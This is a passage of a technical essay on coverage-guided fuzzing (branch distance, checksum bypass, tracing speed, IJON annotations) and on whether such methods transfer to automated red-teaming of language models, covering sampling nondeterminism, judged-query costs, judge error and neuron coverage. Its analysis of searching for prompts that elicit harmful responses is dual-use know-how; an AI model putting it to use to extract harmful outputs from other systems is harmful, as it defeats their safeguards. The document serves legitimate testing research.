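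The idea is older than AFL. Bogdan Korel used it to generate test data in 1990, and Nigel Tracey and colleagues developed it further later in the decade. Chen and Chen adapted it for their fuzzer, Angora, which converts each kind of comparison into a number f that it tries to reduce:

| Condition the fuzzer wants to meet | f | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| a < b | a − b | below 0 |
| a ≤ b | a − b | 0 or below |
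| a > b | b − a | below 0 |
| a ≥ b | b − a | 0 or below |
| a = b | \|a − b\| | exactly 0 |
| a ≠ b | −\|a − b\| | below 0 |

Angora reduces f by gradient descent. It changes each relevant number in the input slightly, runs the program to measure the effect on f, and moves all the numbers in the direction that lowers f.

One of Chen and Chen's example programs checks whether i² − 2j is greater than 0, where i and j are numbers in the input. According to the table, f is 2j − i². Suppose i is 3 and j is 10, so f is 11. Raising i to 4 lowers f by 7, to 4, and raising j to 11 instead increases f by 2, to 13, so the fuzzer should increase i and decrease j. If it changes each number by the amount f changed in that number's test, i rises by 7 to 10 and j falls by 2 to 8. Now f is −84 and the program takes the other branch. This takes only four runs, including the original.

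To use this method, the fuzzer has to identify which bytes form a number. Adding 1 to the highest byte of a four-byte number changes the number by nearly 17 million, so the effect on f would be a poor guide to the effect of smaller changes. Angora infers which bytes belong together by tracking how the program reads them.

Angora also tracks which input bytes affect each comparison and changes only those. This analysis is slow, so Angora runs it only on inputs that reach new branches. Nikolić and Shen found a faster approximation, in which the fuzzer changes a different selection of about half the bytes in each run. It then works out which bytes affect a comparison from the runs in which the compared value changed. For an input of 1,024 bytes, this takes about 20 runs instead of 1,024.

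Even without distances, knowing which bytes to change greatly reduces the number of tries. In the example with four separate checks, a fuzzer that changed only the four relevant bytes would need about 4,096 tries instead of 102,400.

Angora still depends on saved inputs. For each branch it has not yet executed, it keeps an input that reached the same condition but took the other branch, and it starts gradient descent from that input.

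Branch distance measures progress toward a particular goal, while edge coverage rewards anything new. But a tester who uses it still doesn't have to guess where the bugs are, because each unexplored branch provides a goal. (For a language model, the log-probability of a chosen response could play a similar part, but the tester would have to choose the response.)

Angora found 1,541 bugs in LAVA-M's version of `who`, compared with one for AFL in Chen and Chen's test and 194 for Steelix in its developers' test. Chen and Chen attribute much of the difference to checks on values that the program calculated from the input. Steelix could match only values that came directly from the input, whereas Angora could reduce the distance between the compared values in both kinds of check.

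The comparison with AFL probably exaggerates the gain. When Wang and colleagues ran AFL with ordinary branch coverage, it found 261 bugs in a similar version of `who`, so AFL's result appears to depend heavily on how researchers run it. RedQueen, though its method is simpler than Angora's, later found more bugs than Angora in the LAVA-M version, 2,462 in total.

### Smaller gains on ordinary programs

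LAVA-M's bugs are behind difficult comparisons, which makes it an unusually favorable test for these methods. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine fuzzers on 21 ordinary programs, using five 24-hour runs of each fuzzer on every program and counting the edges executed.

| Fuzzer | Average edges |
|---|---|
| AFL | 4,626 |
| AFL with a dictionary | 5,094 |
| AFL++ | 4,749 |
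| AFL++ with RedQueen's method | 4,963 |
| Angora | 4,868 |

Angora executed about 5% more edges than AFL, and RedQueen's method raised AFL++'s total by a similar amount. A dictionary helped AFL more, adding about 10%. The dictionary was a list of constants that the researchers extracted automatically from the target's code. The fuzzer inserts randomly chosen entries into the input at random positions.

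With 200 entries and 100 positions, the right combination of entry and position comes up once in 20,000 tries on average, compared with once in 4.3 billion for four random bytes.

Averages hide large differences between programs. In `jhead`, a utility that reads data stored in photographs, AFL executed 156 edges without a dictionary and 801 with one, while Angora executed only 157. Chen and Chen had reported that Angora more than doubled AFL's coverage of `jhead`. The two studies used different time limits and measured coverage differently, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

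The time RedQueen's method took also varied. In Aschermann and colleagues' test on `readelf`, it took about 21 minutes of a ten-hour run. When Wu and colleagues tested the AFL++ version on the same utility, it took 21 of the 24 hours but found only about a fifth of the edges. They also examined 271 cases where the fuzzer had failed to pass a check against a constant. Each time, it had recorded the right constant but had not found the right place for it in the input.

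Angora and the fuzzers that use logical solvers had more trouble with a condition the more conditions came before it. QSYM, which uses a solver, solved 23.6% of the conditions that came after 10 others and 15.0% of those that came after 20.

The barriers were mostly simple. Of those that AFL passed only with a dictionary, 98.1% were equality checks. Wu and colleagues also found that 92.3% of the equality checks that ordinary fuzzers failed but at least one other method passed compared part of the input directly with a constant in the program's code. In those cases, the program already contained the value needed to pass.

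Their own fuzzer, CDFuzz, gives each seed a separate dictionary containing only constants from comparisons that the seed reached and failed. With fewer irrelevant entries to try, CDFuzz executed an average of 6,033 edges, 18% more than AFL with a single dictionary for the whole program.

### When a yes-or-no value hides the distance

Branch distance is useful only if it changes as the input gets closer to passing. Many programs first check the input and store the result as a yes-or-no value, called a flag, and later test only the flag.

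```
ok = table[x]        # 1 if x is 0xabad1dea, otherwise 0
if ok is 1:
    crash
```

The distance at the `if`, |ok − 1|, is 0 for one value of x and 1 for the other 4.3 billion or so. If the fuzzer changes x slightly, the distance almost always stays at 1, even when x is next to the right value. When the gradient is zero, Angora draws new values at random, so its search becomes the blind guessing that the distance was supposed to replace.

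Splitting the comparison doesn't help, because the flag has no partly correct values. Copying doesn't help either, because RedQueen would detect a comparison of 0 with 1 and try writing a 1 into the input, which is unrelated to the required number.

If the program calculates the flag `ok` by directly comparing x with 0xabad1dea, a fuzzer can still detect progress by monitoring that comparison instead of only the final `if`. If the program uses a table instead, there may be no earlier comparison to monitor. Aschermann and colleagues found a similar obstacle in some of the utilities they tested, which used a string from the input to look up a number and then worked only with the number.

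A yes-or-no result can leave out a lot of information, as an example from Nikolić and Shen shows. A program adds 10 to an input byte and checks whether the result is 50. A fuzzer that records only the outcome of the check can't detect that the byte matters until it happens to set it to 40. If the fuzzer records the calculated value, any change to the byte shows that the byte affects the check.

### Checksums and hashes

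A checksum is a number calculated from data and stored with it so that a program can detect damage. When the program reads the data, it recalculates the number and rejects the data if the two numbers differ.

Suppose a fuzzer starts from a valid image and changes the picture in a way that would trigger a bug. The stored checksum is now wrong, so the program rejects the file before decoding the picture. To reach the bug, the fuzzer has to make the right change and write the matching checksum in the same try. A four-byte checksum makes success about 4.3 billion times less likely. A file with the right change but the wrong checksum takes the same path through the program as one with a completely random picture, so the fuzzer has no reason to keep it.

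Splitting the comparison lets the fuzzer correct the stored checksum one byte at a time, since changing the stored value needn't affect the calculated one. But the next change to the picture makes the checksum wrong again.

A program can also calculate a four-byte hash of the input, a number designed to change unpredictably whenever the input changes, and compare it with a constant. If the comparison is split into bytes, the fuzzer can detect and save an input whose hash has the right first byte. But mutating that input produces an unrelated hash, whose first byte is right only once in 256 tries. The fuzzer still has to get all four bytes right at once, which takes 4.3 billion tries on average.

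Branch distance is no better, because the distance between two hashes is unrelated to how similar the inputs were. RedQueen's method also fails, because the hash does not normally appear in the input, so there is nothing to replace.

RedQueen can often get past stored checksums, however, by temporarily removing the check. It looks for comparisons in which one value comes from the input, neither is a constant, and the values change when it randomizes the input. It modifies the program so that these comparisons always succeed, then continues fuzzing. When it finds an input with new coverage, it repairs the checksums by copying the calculated values into the input. It adds the repaired input to the corpus only if it still produces new coverage in the original program.

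When a file has several checksums, a fuzzer must repair them in the right order. In Aschermann and colleagues' example, an input ends with the letters "RQ", whose character codes are 82 and 81. An inner checksum must equal their sum, 163. An outer checksum must equal the sum of all the bytes after it, including those of the inner checksum. The inner field initially holds "abcdefgh", so the outer checksum would have to be 967. Once RedQueen writes 163 in the inner field, the outer checksum must be 326 instead. If RedQueen had corrected the outer checksum first, it would have had to correct it again.

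PNG images have this kind of nesting, and the researchers tested the method on a small PNG library. They compared RedQueen with kAFL, the fuzzer it extends, in 15 one-hour runs. With the library's checksum checks removed, kAFL reached much more code with a dictionary than without one, and RedQueen matched that coverage without a dictionary. With the checks in place, kAFL made little progress even with the dictionary, while RedQueen did as well as before. A dictionary can supply constants, but not the right checksum for a file the fuzzer hasn't created yet.

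RedQueen still depends on finding the compared value in the input. If the program first decompresses the data, that value may not appear in the file in any form RedQueen recognizes. The same is true of base64, which represents binary data as text, although the researchers say they could easily add support for it.

### Programs designed to resist fuzzing

A developer can also create such obstacles on purpose. In the conference talk *AFLs Blindspot And How To Resist AFL Fuzzing For Arbitrary ELF Binaries*, Li (2018) describes an assignment for computer-security students. Li would write a simple program with a bug, give students only the compiled version, and expect them to spend hours finding the bug. AFL spoiled the exercise, and one of Li's slides shows that it had found a crash with only seven paths recorded. Li therefore looked for ways to make compiled programs resist AFL.

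A developer could replace a check for "MAGICHDR" with a check for its hash. The program would accept practically the same inputs as before and contain the same bugs. The fuzzer could use the same mutations and run almost as many inputs per second. But it could no longer build up the eight characters one at a time or copy them from the comparison, so it would have to guess all eight at once.

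## The cost and repeatability of observing a run

A coverage-guided fuzzer discards nearly every input it generates. In *Full-speed Fuzzing*, Nagy and Hicks (2018) ran AFL for an hour on each of eight programs and counted the inputs it saved for new coverage. AFL saved about one input in 23,000 for djpeg, the image decoder from Zalewski's experiment, and one in 360,000 for cjson, a JSON parser. The average over the eight programs was about one in 16,000.

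To find these few inputs, the fuzzer has to check the coverage of every input it runs. Running and tracing inputs took up 92% of AFL's time in the experiment, so if tracing doubles the time each run takes, the fuzzer tests about half as many inputs.

How much tracing slows a program depends on whether the tester has the source code. If so, the compiler can add the instrumentation, which increased running time by an average of 36% in Nagy and Hicks's tests. Tracing was much slower when AFL was used without the source code. QEMU, an emulator that translates the program's instructions as it runs, added 612%, and Dyninst, which rewrites the compiled program beforehand, added 518%. An input that normally takes 1 millisecond would take 1.36 milliseconds with compiler instrumentation and 7.12 with QEMU.

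### Tracing only when something is new

Nagy and Hicks's tool, UnTracer, avoids most of this overhead by making two copies of the program. The first has an interrupt, an instruction that stops the program, at the start of every block. The second has ordinary tracing.

The fuzzer runs every input on the first copy and discards those that reach no interrupt, because they executed no new block. When an input does reach one, the fuzzer runs it again on the second copy to record its full coverage. It then removes the interrupts from every block the input executed, so later inputs run through those blocks at normal speed.

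An input that executes a new block takes about twice as long as it would with tracing alone, but such inputs soon become rare. If a fuzzer runs 10,000 inputs that take 1 millisecond each, and one of them executes a new block, the whole set takes 71 seconds with QEMU and 10 seconds with UnTracer's method, plus a few milliseconds for the one traced run. Over 24 hours, UnTracer's average overhead was 0.3%.

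UnTracer detects new blocks, but not new edges or counts. Suppose block A can jump to C either directly or through B. After one input has taken the route A→B→C, none of the three blocks still has an interrupt, so UnTracer doesn't detect the new edge when a later input jumps directly from A to C. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2021) reports that an average of 22% of edges in eight programs could cause this problem.

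Their fuzzer, HeXcite, solves it for most such edges by giving the jump from A to C an invalid destination address. The first input to take the jump crashes the program. The fuzzer then runs that input on the traced copy, and if the copy doesn't crash, the altered jump caused the first crash. To track counts, HeXcite adds a counter to each loop and places an interrupt where the count would enter a new bucket.

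### What speed is worth

HeXcite ran 2.8 times as many inputs per day as AFL with compiler instrumentation, and 11.4 times as many as AFL with QEMU. The gains in coverage were much smaller, 1.1% and 23.1%. It found 46% more bugs than AFL with compiler instrumentation, and about six times as many as AFL with QEMU. (The researchers were evaluating their own tool, and they used its best configuration in each comparison.)

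Speed doesn't make up for a coarser signal. UnTracer was about as fast as HeXcite but recorded only blocks. AFL with compiler instrumentation was much slower, but it recorded edges and counts, and it reached more code than UnTracer on all eight open-source programs.

Large increases in speed often bring only small increases in coverage. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) cites Böhme and Falk's finding that a linear increase in coverage requires an exponential increase in the number of inputs. For example, if multiplying the number of inputs by ten adds 500 edges, adding another 500 requires multiplying it by ten again.

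Wolff and colleagues also examined whether execution speed affects which fuzzer does best. They ran four fuzzers on 11 programs, with 24 starting corpora for each program. The average running time of the starting inputs had no obvious connection with final coverage, but LibFuzzer ranked lower when those inputs were slow. The paper contradicts itself about AFL++, stating in one place that slower inputs improved its ranking and in another that faster ones did. Program size mattered much more. Because the study varied the speed of the inputs rather than the fuzzers, it provides only indirect evidence about the value of faster tracing.

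### One run is usually enough

A program normally executes the same edges each time it receives the same input. A fuzzer can therefore decide whether to keep an input after a single run, and a saved input will normally reach the same code again later.

Some targets are less stable because they use random numbers, check the time, or keep data from one run to the next. Multithreaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once, can also vary because the operating system decides when to switch between threads. Suppose it switches from a thread in block A to another thread, which enters block F. If the threads share the `previous` variable in AFL's instrumentation, AFL increments the counter for A→F, although the program contains no such jump. AFL might then save the input for an edge that never appears again.

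To detect this, AFL runs each newly saved input several more times, a step called calibration, and marks any counters that change between runs. AFL++ then ignores those counters when it looks for new coverage. The tester can also make the program more stable, for example by making it use the same random numbers on every run or leaving the threaded code uninstrumented.

Calibration adds little computation because the fuzzer calibrates only the inputs it saves. If it saves one input in 16,000 and runs that input eight more times, the total number of runs increases by 0.05%.

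### Why a language model's responses vary

One response from a language model provides much less information than one run of a program. A prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time will appear harmless in about 99 out of 100 runs.

A setting called temperature controls how much the choice of tokens varies. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. The same prompt should then always produce the same response, but in practice it often doesn't.

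In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

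Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The response to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication with the same data 1,000 times and got identical results, so they reject the common explanation that the variation comes from the processor's cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

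These differences matter most when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Once two responses differ by one token, the model calculates later probabilities from different text, so the responses can diverge further.

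Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of them was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 questions, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. A few changed answers have a large effect on a test this short. For the two models that did not reason at length, the standard deviation was below 2 points. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, almost eliminated the variation.

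*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities of individual tokens varied significantly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but very little when they were near 0 or 1. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri and Chan, 2026) found that batch size has little effect on the internal values a model calculates while it processes the prompt. A tester with access to these values could therefore get a more repeatable observation from them than from the text of the response.

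### What repeatability can and can't fix

Software can prevent this variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The change also slowed generation. A smaller model on one GPU took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each, up from 26 seconds.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic inference slows SGLang, a program for running language models, by 34% on average. Users can also give each request a random seed, a number that determines all the random choices, so that the same prompt and seed give the same response even above temperature zero.

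Testers who use a company's hosted model may not have these options. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, so a tester cannot even request temperature zero.

Even if runs were completely repeatable, the tester would see only one response to each prompt. At temperature zero, a harmful response with a probability of 1% might never appear. Fixing the random numbers lets the tester reproduce a harmful response after finding it, as a programmer reproduces a crash. But if the response depended on unusual random choices, mutations of the prompt may be no more likely than other prompts to produce another harmful response. To judge whether the prompt is a good seed for further mutations, the tester needs to sample it repeatedly and estimate how often it produces harmful responses.

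### The price of a judged query

Testing a prompt usually takes two model calls, one for the response and one for the judge's score. In LMSYS's tests, one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model handled 256 requests, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, in about 31 seconds, or roughly 500 a minute. If the judge were the same size and handled texts of similar length, testing 1,000 prompts a minute would take about four such GPUs. With 8,192 tokens of input and output, one GPU handled only about nine requests a minute.

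Anthropic's 2026 price list gives a rough idea of the cost of using a hosted model. Cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens, one-twentieth of the normal price, so ordinary input costs $2. In a 2025 list from Anthropic, output cost five times as much as input. If that ratio still holds, a million tokens of output cost $10.

Suppose the prompt and the response have 500 tokens each, and the judge reads both along with 500 tokens of instructions. The two calls then use 2,000 input tokens, which cost $0.004. The response costs $0.005, and the judge's score adds almost nothing, so the total is just under one cent. At 1,000 judged queries a minute, that is about $13,000 a day.

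The 2025 list also offers a 50% discount for large batches of requests that the company can process at its own pace. A search can use this discount if it tests thousands of prompts at a time, but not if it needs each result before choosing the next prompt.

### A day's budget

A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second and a tester who makes 1,000 judged queries a minute can do the following in a day:

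| | Fuzzer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 86.4 million | 1.44 million |
| Runs for each input | 1 | 20 |
| Inputs tested | 86.4 million | 72,000 |

These speeds are illustrative, and the tester could buy more queries. But at these speeds the fuzzer makes 60 times as many runs as the tester and tests 1,200 times as many inputs.

Even with 20 samples, the tester's estimates are rough. If a prompt produces some behavior with probability p, the standard error of an estimate of p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 20, this is 11 percentage points. When the tester compares two such prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points. Halving these errors takes four times as many samples per prompt, which would reduce the number of prompts from 72,000 to 18,000.

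A small sample will usually miss rare harmful behavior. If a prompt produces a harmful response 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 20 samples is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The tester then can't distinguish the prompt from one that never produces a harmful response.

### When the judge is wrong

More samples reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a share r of responses is harmful. The judge flags a share s of the harmful responses and also, by mistake, a share f of the harmless ones. The share of all responses that it flags is then

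rs + (1 − r)f.

If harmful responses are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose one response in a million is harmful, and the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful responses but also flags 1% of harmless ones. A day's 1.44 million queries would contain one or two harmful responses, while the judge would flag about 14,400 harmless ones. (These error rates are only an illustration, as actual rates depend on the judge and on the responses it has to score.)

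The tester could have a person or a better judge check every flagged response, since these would still be far fewer than the total, but this check would not find harmful responses that the first judge missed. If the first judge's score also decides which prompts to save, the search may favor prompts whose responses the judge scores incorrectly.

### How false stepping stones accumulate

Suppose the tester saves any prompt whose 20 responses appear to show something new, and that 5% of prompts get saved through chance variation alone. The tester would then save about 3,600 prompts a day by mistake. If one prompt in 10,000 were a real stepping stone, the day's prompts would include only about seven. A search that picked each saved prompt equally often would start from a real stepping stone about once in 500 tries.

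The tester can retest saved prompts, as AFL does in calibration. Another 20 samples for each of the 3,600 prompts would take 72,000 queries, or 5% of the day's total, and reduce the mistakes to about 180. Two more rounds would leave less than one mistake on average and need few queries, because few prompts remain.

Retesting also discards some real stepping stones. If each has an 80% chance of passing a test, it has a 41% chance of passing all four, so only about three of the seven would remain. Retesting would not remove the judge's consistent mistakes, because the judge would repeat them.

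A lucky response can also cause input shadowing. If the first prompt to show a new behavior does so only once in a thousand tries, AFL's rule would still discard a later prompt that showed it half the time. In a stable program the first saved input reaches the new edge every time, so the fuzzer loses less by discarding the second. (An archive that can replace old prompts with better ones would reduce this problem, provided that its estimates were accurate enough to tell which was better.)

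### Could better mutations make up for fewer runs?

Better inputs might let a tester find as much with fewer runs. Random byte changes mostly introduce spelling mistakes into a prompt. A language model can instead reword the request, place it in a different situation or translate it, and nearly every result will be a meaningful prompt. Calling the model to write these mutations adds to the cost, though one call can produce several.

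With 1,200 times fewer inputs, the tester of a language model would need a share of useful mutations 1,200 times higher to produce the same number of useful prompts. If one mutation in 10,000 is useful to an ordinary fuzzer, about 12% would have to be useful to the tester. The tester may not need a rate that high, however. If the pattern reported by Böhme and Falk also applies to language models, the first discoveries take relatively few tries, and a much smaller search would miss only the later ones, which take more tries.

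Fuzzing results show that better mutations can help a lot, as when a dictionary supplies four-byte constants. But that dictionary's entries came from the program's own code, and there may be no comparable list of phrases that produce a rare response from a language model.

Driller combines AFL with a method for solving difficult conditions. Nagy and Hicks found that only 0.0065% of its inputs increased coverage, compared with 0.026% for ordinary AFL when both used QEMU. Even a fuzzer with a more sophisticated way of generating inputs can therefore discard more than 99.99% of them. The two fuzzers ran on different programs, so these figures don't show that Driller's mutations were worse.

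Model-written mutations might succeed much more often, since slightly rewording a prompt can change the whole subject of the response. But most new subjects are no closer to a harmful response than the old one, so the tester still needs a guidance signal to choose which prompts to mutate next.

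## What could stand in for a branch in a language model

Edge coverage guides a fuzzer well when a program takes different paths through its code to produce different behavior. In some ordinary programs, though, most differences in behavior occur without a change in path.

An interpreter, a program that runs scripts, is one example. It reads an instruction from the script, jumps to the code for that instruction, and comes back for the next one. In a small interpreter with five instructions, a script that uses all five executes nearly every edge. A second script could use the same five in a different order and delete the wrong customer's records. The second script executes no new edge, so the fuzzer discards it unless one of AFL's counts falls in a new bucket. The two scripts differ in the order of their instructions and the values they work on, both of which the interpreter stores as data.

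### Showing the fuzzer a program's data

*SandPuppy* illustrates the same problem with a maze. Each character of the input moves a player one square, and the program stores the player's position in two variables, x and y. The code for moving left is the same wherever the player stands. Once the fuzzer has tried all four directions and walked into a wall, a run that gets halfway to the exit executes the same edges as one that moves back and forth near the entrance.

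IJON, an extension of AFL, lets a person tell the fuzzer which data matter. *IJON* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a person could previously do little to help a fuzzer except supply a dictionary or new seeds. The tester adds a short annotation to the program, usually one line. For the maze, this line combines x and y into a single number and marks the corresponding entry in AFL's map. AFL's ordinary novelty rule then counts each square of the maze as new the first time a run reaches it.

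A maze in docs.rs' *afl 0.18.1*, a package for fuzzing programs written in Rust, shows how much this can reduce the number of tries. The maze has 31 × 31 squares, and the solution given with it takes about 150 moves. There are roughly 10^90 sequences of 150 moves, so guessing the whole solution at once is hopeless. Suppose the fuzzer saves one input for each square it reaches, and each mutation adds one random move to the end of a saved input. Even if the corpus already held 961 inputs, one for every square, the earlier formula kN/p would give 150 × 961 × 4, or about 577,000 tries. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes less than ten minutes.

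The same approach lets a fuzzer with IJON play and complete levels of the commercial game Super Mario Bros., according to *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, RUB-SysSec's code repository for the tool.

Other annotations in the repository reward inputs that maximize a chosen value, such as how far right Mario gets, or that reduce the distance between two values. These require the tester to know which direction leads to the goal. With the maze annotation, the tester only has to know that position matters and can leave the fuzzer to find the exit.

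Choosing which variables to annotate is the difficult part. Every variable holds some state, and Paliath and colleagues warn that annotating too many overwhelms the fuzzer with useless inputs. Their tool, SandPuppy, tries to choose automatically. It fuzzes the program for a while and records every value that each integer variable takes. It then ignores variables that only ever have one value, which are probably constants, and variables that take only the values 0 and 1, which usually control a branch that the fuzzer can already detect.

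SandPuppy then looks for variables that fit a few familiar patterns. A variable whose highest value rises with the length of the input is probably a counter. One that takes a small set of values, each assigned on a different line of code, probably records something like the type of a message. It also looks for related variables, such as x and y. It annotates the chosen variables, fuzzes the program again, and repeats the process with the new inputs.

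Paliath and colleagues report that SandPuppy solved mazes and levels of Super Mario Bros. without human help. It also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities (eleven in the paper's ethics statement) in PcapPlusPlus, a library for network traffic. Paliath and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues in which human-assisted fuzzers found more vulnerabilities than automatic ones while executing less code.

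Both tools depend on program variables that have a recognizable meaning and a manageable number of possible values. The numbers inside a language model have neither property.

### The same operations for every prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, write the two steps in each block roughly as follows, where h stands for the lists that enter the block:

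```
h'     = h  + attention(h)
next h = h' + MLP(h')
```

In each block, the attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then transforms each token's list of numbers separately. After the last block, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, has 32 blocks, and every prompt goes through all of them.

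Two questions with the same number of tokens, one about poison and one about pastry, go through the same multiplications and additions on different numbers. None of these steps is a branch that runs only when the user asks about poison. A fuzzer that recorded the edges in the model's software would therefore find almost every reachable edge in the first few runs.

A longer response repeats the calculation more times, so AFL's counts would vary with response length. But a 200-token refusal and a 200-token harmful answer would produce the same counts.

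Kexin Pei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks such as image classifiers. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code of every network tested, but activated at most 34% of the neurons in any of them. A neuron is an individual unit of a network that produces one number, its activation, for a given input.

The comparison shows that code coverage stops being informative almost immediately, but it is much weaker evidence for neuron coverage, the alternative that Pei and colleagues proposed. Any measurement that ten inputs don't bring to 100% would look better than code coverage here, whether or not it helps find failures.

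### Expert routing

Some language models contain real branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A tester could treat each expert in each layer as an edge.

This kind of coverage would fill up quickly. Suppose each layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight for every token. If all experts are equally likely to be picked, independently for each token, the chance that a text of 1,000 tokens never uses a particular expert is (1 − 8/256)^1000, or about one in 60 trillion. Real routers choose less evenly, so a few experts might be used only for unusual text, and reaching one of them could be informative.

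The tester could instead record which eight experts the router picked together. A single layer has about 400 trillion such combinations, so almost every token could produce a new one, and the fuzzer would save nearly every prompt.

### What a replacement would have to provide

These examples suggest three questions to ask about any replacement for branches. One is whether the system already contains the divisions, so that the tester doesn't have to invent them. Another is whether there are enough divisions that the search doesn't run out of new ones immediately, but few enough that it doesn't find a new one in every input.

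The last question is whether a failure requires reaching certain stand-ins for branches, as triggering a bug in a program requires executing the faulty code. Without that connection, a search can keep finding new stand-ins indefinitely without getting closer to a failure.

Edges satisfy all three conditions in most programs. The position in a maze satisfies them too, although a person has to know which variables hold it.

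### Turning activations into coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation has exceeded some threshold on at least one input. A fuzzer can use it like edge coverage, saving any input that activates a neuron no earlier input activated.

Suppose a network has three neurons, A, B and C. The first prompt produces activations of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, and the second produces 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Whether the fuzzer saves the second prompt depends on the threshold:

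| Threshold | Activated by the first prompt | Newly activated by the second | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A, B, C | none | discarded |
| 0.5 | B | A | saved |
| 0.75 | B | none | discarded |

An `if` statement has no such setting because the program itself determines where one outcome ends and the other begins. A network uses the activation as it is, so 0.51 has almost the same effect as 0.49. Some networks come closer to having a natural boundary because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but many newer language models use smooth functions instead.

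Researchers set the threshold by hand. Typical activations differed so much between models that Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 for OPT-125M (a small model), 0.25 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.75 for Pythia-12B and 50 for Gemma-2-27B-it. Activations also differ within a model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average and spread of the highest activations increased from earlier blocks to later ones, so the same threshold was harder to reach in some blocks than in others.

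The threshold also determines how soon the search runs out of new neurons. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured the coverage of 5,000 ordinary texts on several models. On BERT, an older model that mainly classifies text, the texts covered 100% of neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 83.0% at 0.75. On Llama 2, they covered 96.6% and 37.1% at the same thresholds. A fuzzer starting with these texts at the lower threshold would have no new neurons left to cover on BERT.

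One finer criterion records the most active neuron in each layer and treats the whole set as a pattern. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 1,500 ordinary prompts, the attention layers produced 1,500 different patterns. Adding 500 paraphrases of earlier prompts, such as "Name the capital city of France" for "What is the capital of France?", produced 495 more, so a search guided by this criterion would save almost every rewording.

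Between these extremes, a tester can divide each neuron's usual range into, say, 100 intervals, or count a neuron as covered only when its activation leaves that range. Both methods require finding the usual range from training data. Ren and colleagues could do this because they had adapted their models to particular tasks with datasets of limited size. Zhou and colleagues ruled it out for general-purpose models because processing all the training data would take too long. In their experiment, storing the internal values for only 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

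### Does a failure need a new neuron?

With a suitable threshold, neuron coverage can give a search a finite number of things to discover, but it lacks the connection between new coverage and failures that makes edges useful to a fuzzer. A neuron below the threshold still contributes to the response. A harmful response can also come from an unusual combination of activations that have all occurred before, so even full coverage wouldn't rule out any failure or show where to look for one.

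Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the connection in a 2020 paper titled *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took existing methods for generating adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network makes a mistake, and modified them to also increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to test sets that found fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural, and produced some of the network's possible answers more often than others.

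Ren and colleagues ran a related test on language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with a change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and one with a change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If neuron coverage responds to errors, the copies that caused wrong answers should increase it noticeably more than the other copies.

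The changes that caused errors raised coverage only slightly more than the harmless changes did. On models of the type that most chatbots use, harmless changes raised the share of neurons that had gone outside their usual range by 21.6 percentage points, and changes that caused errors raised it by 22.1. With simple neuron coverage, the largest gap for these models was at a threshold of 0.75, where the increases were 1.9 and 4.1 points. Averaged over all the criteria and types of model, the changes that caused errors added only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but nearly all the new coverage came simply from changing the text.

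Neuron coverage did respond to variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by slightly altering a small selection of them. In 44 of 56 comparisons, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order, with the most varied set highest. Coverage could therefore help remove repetitive tests, but most differences between prompts don't bring them closer to causing a failure.

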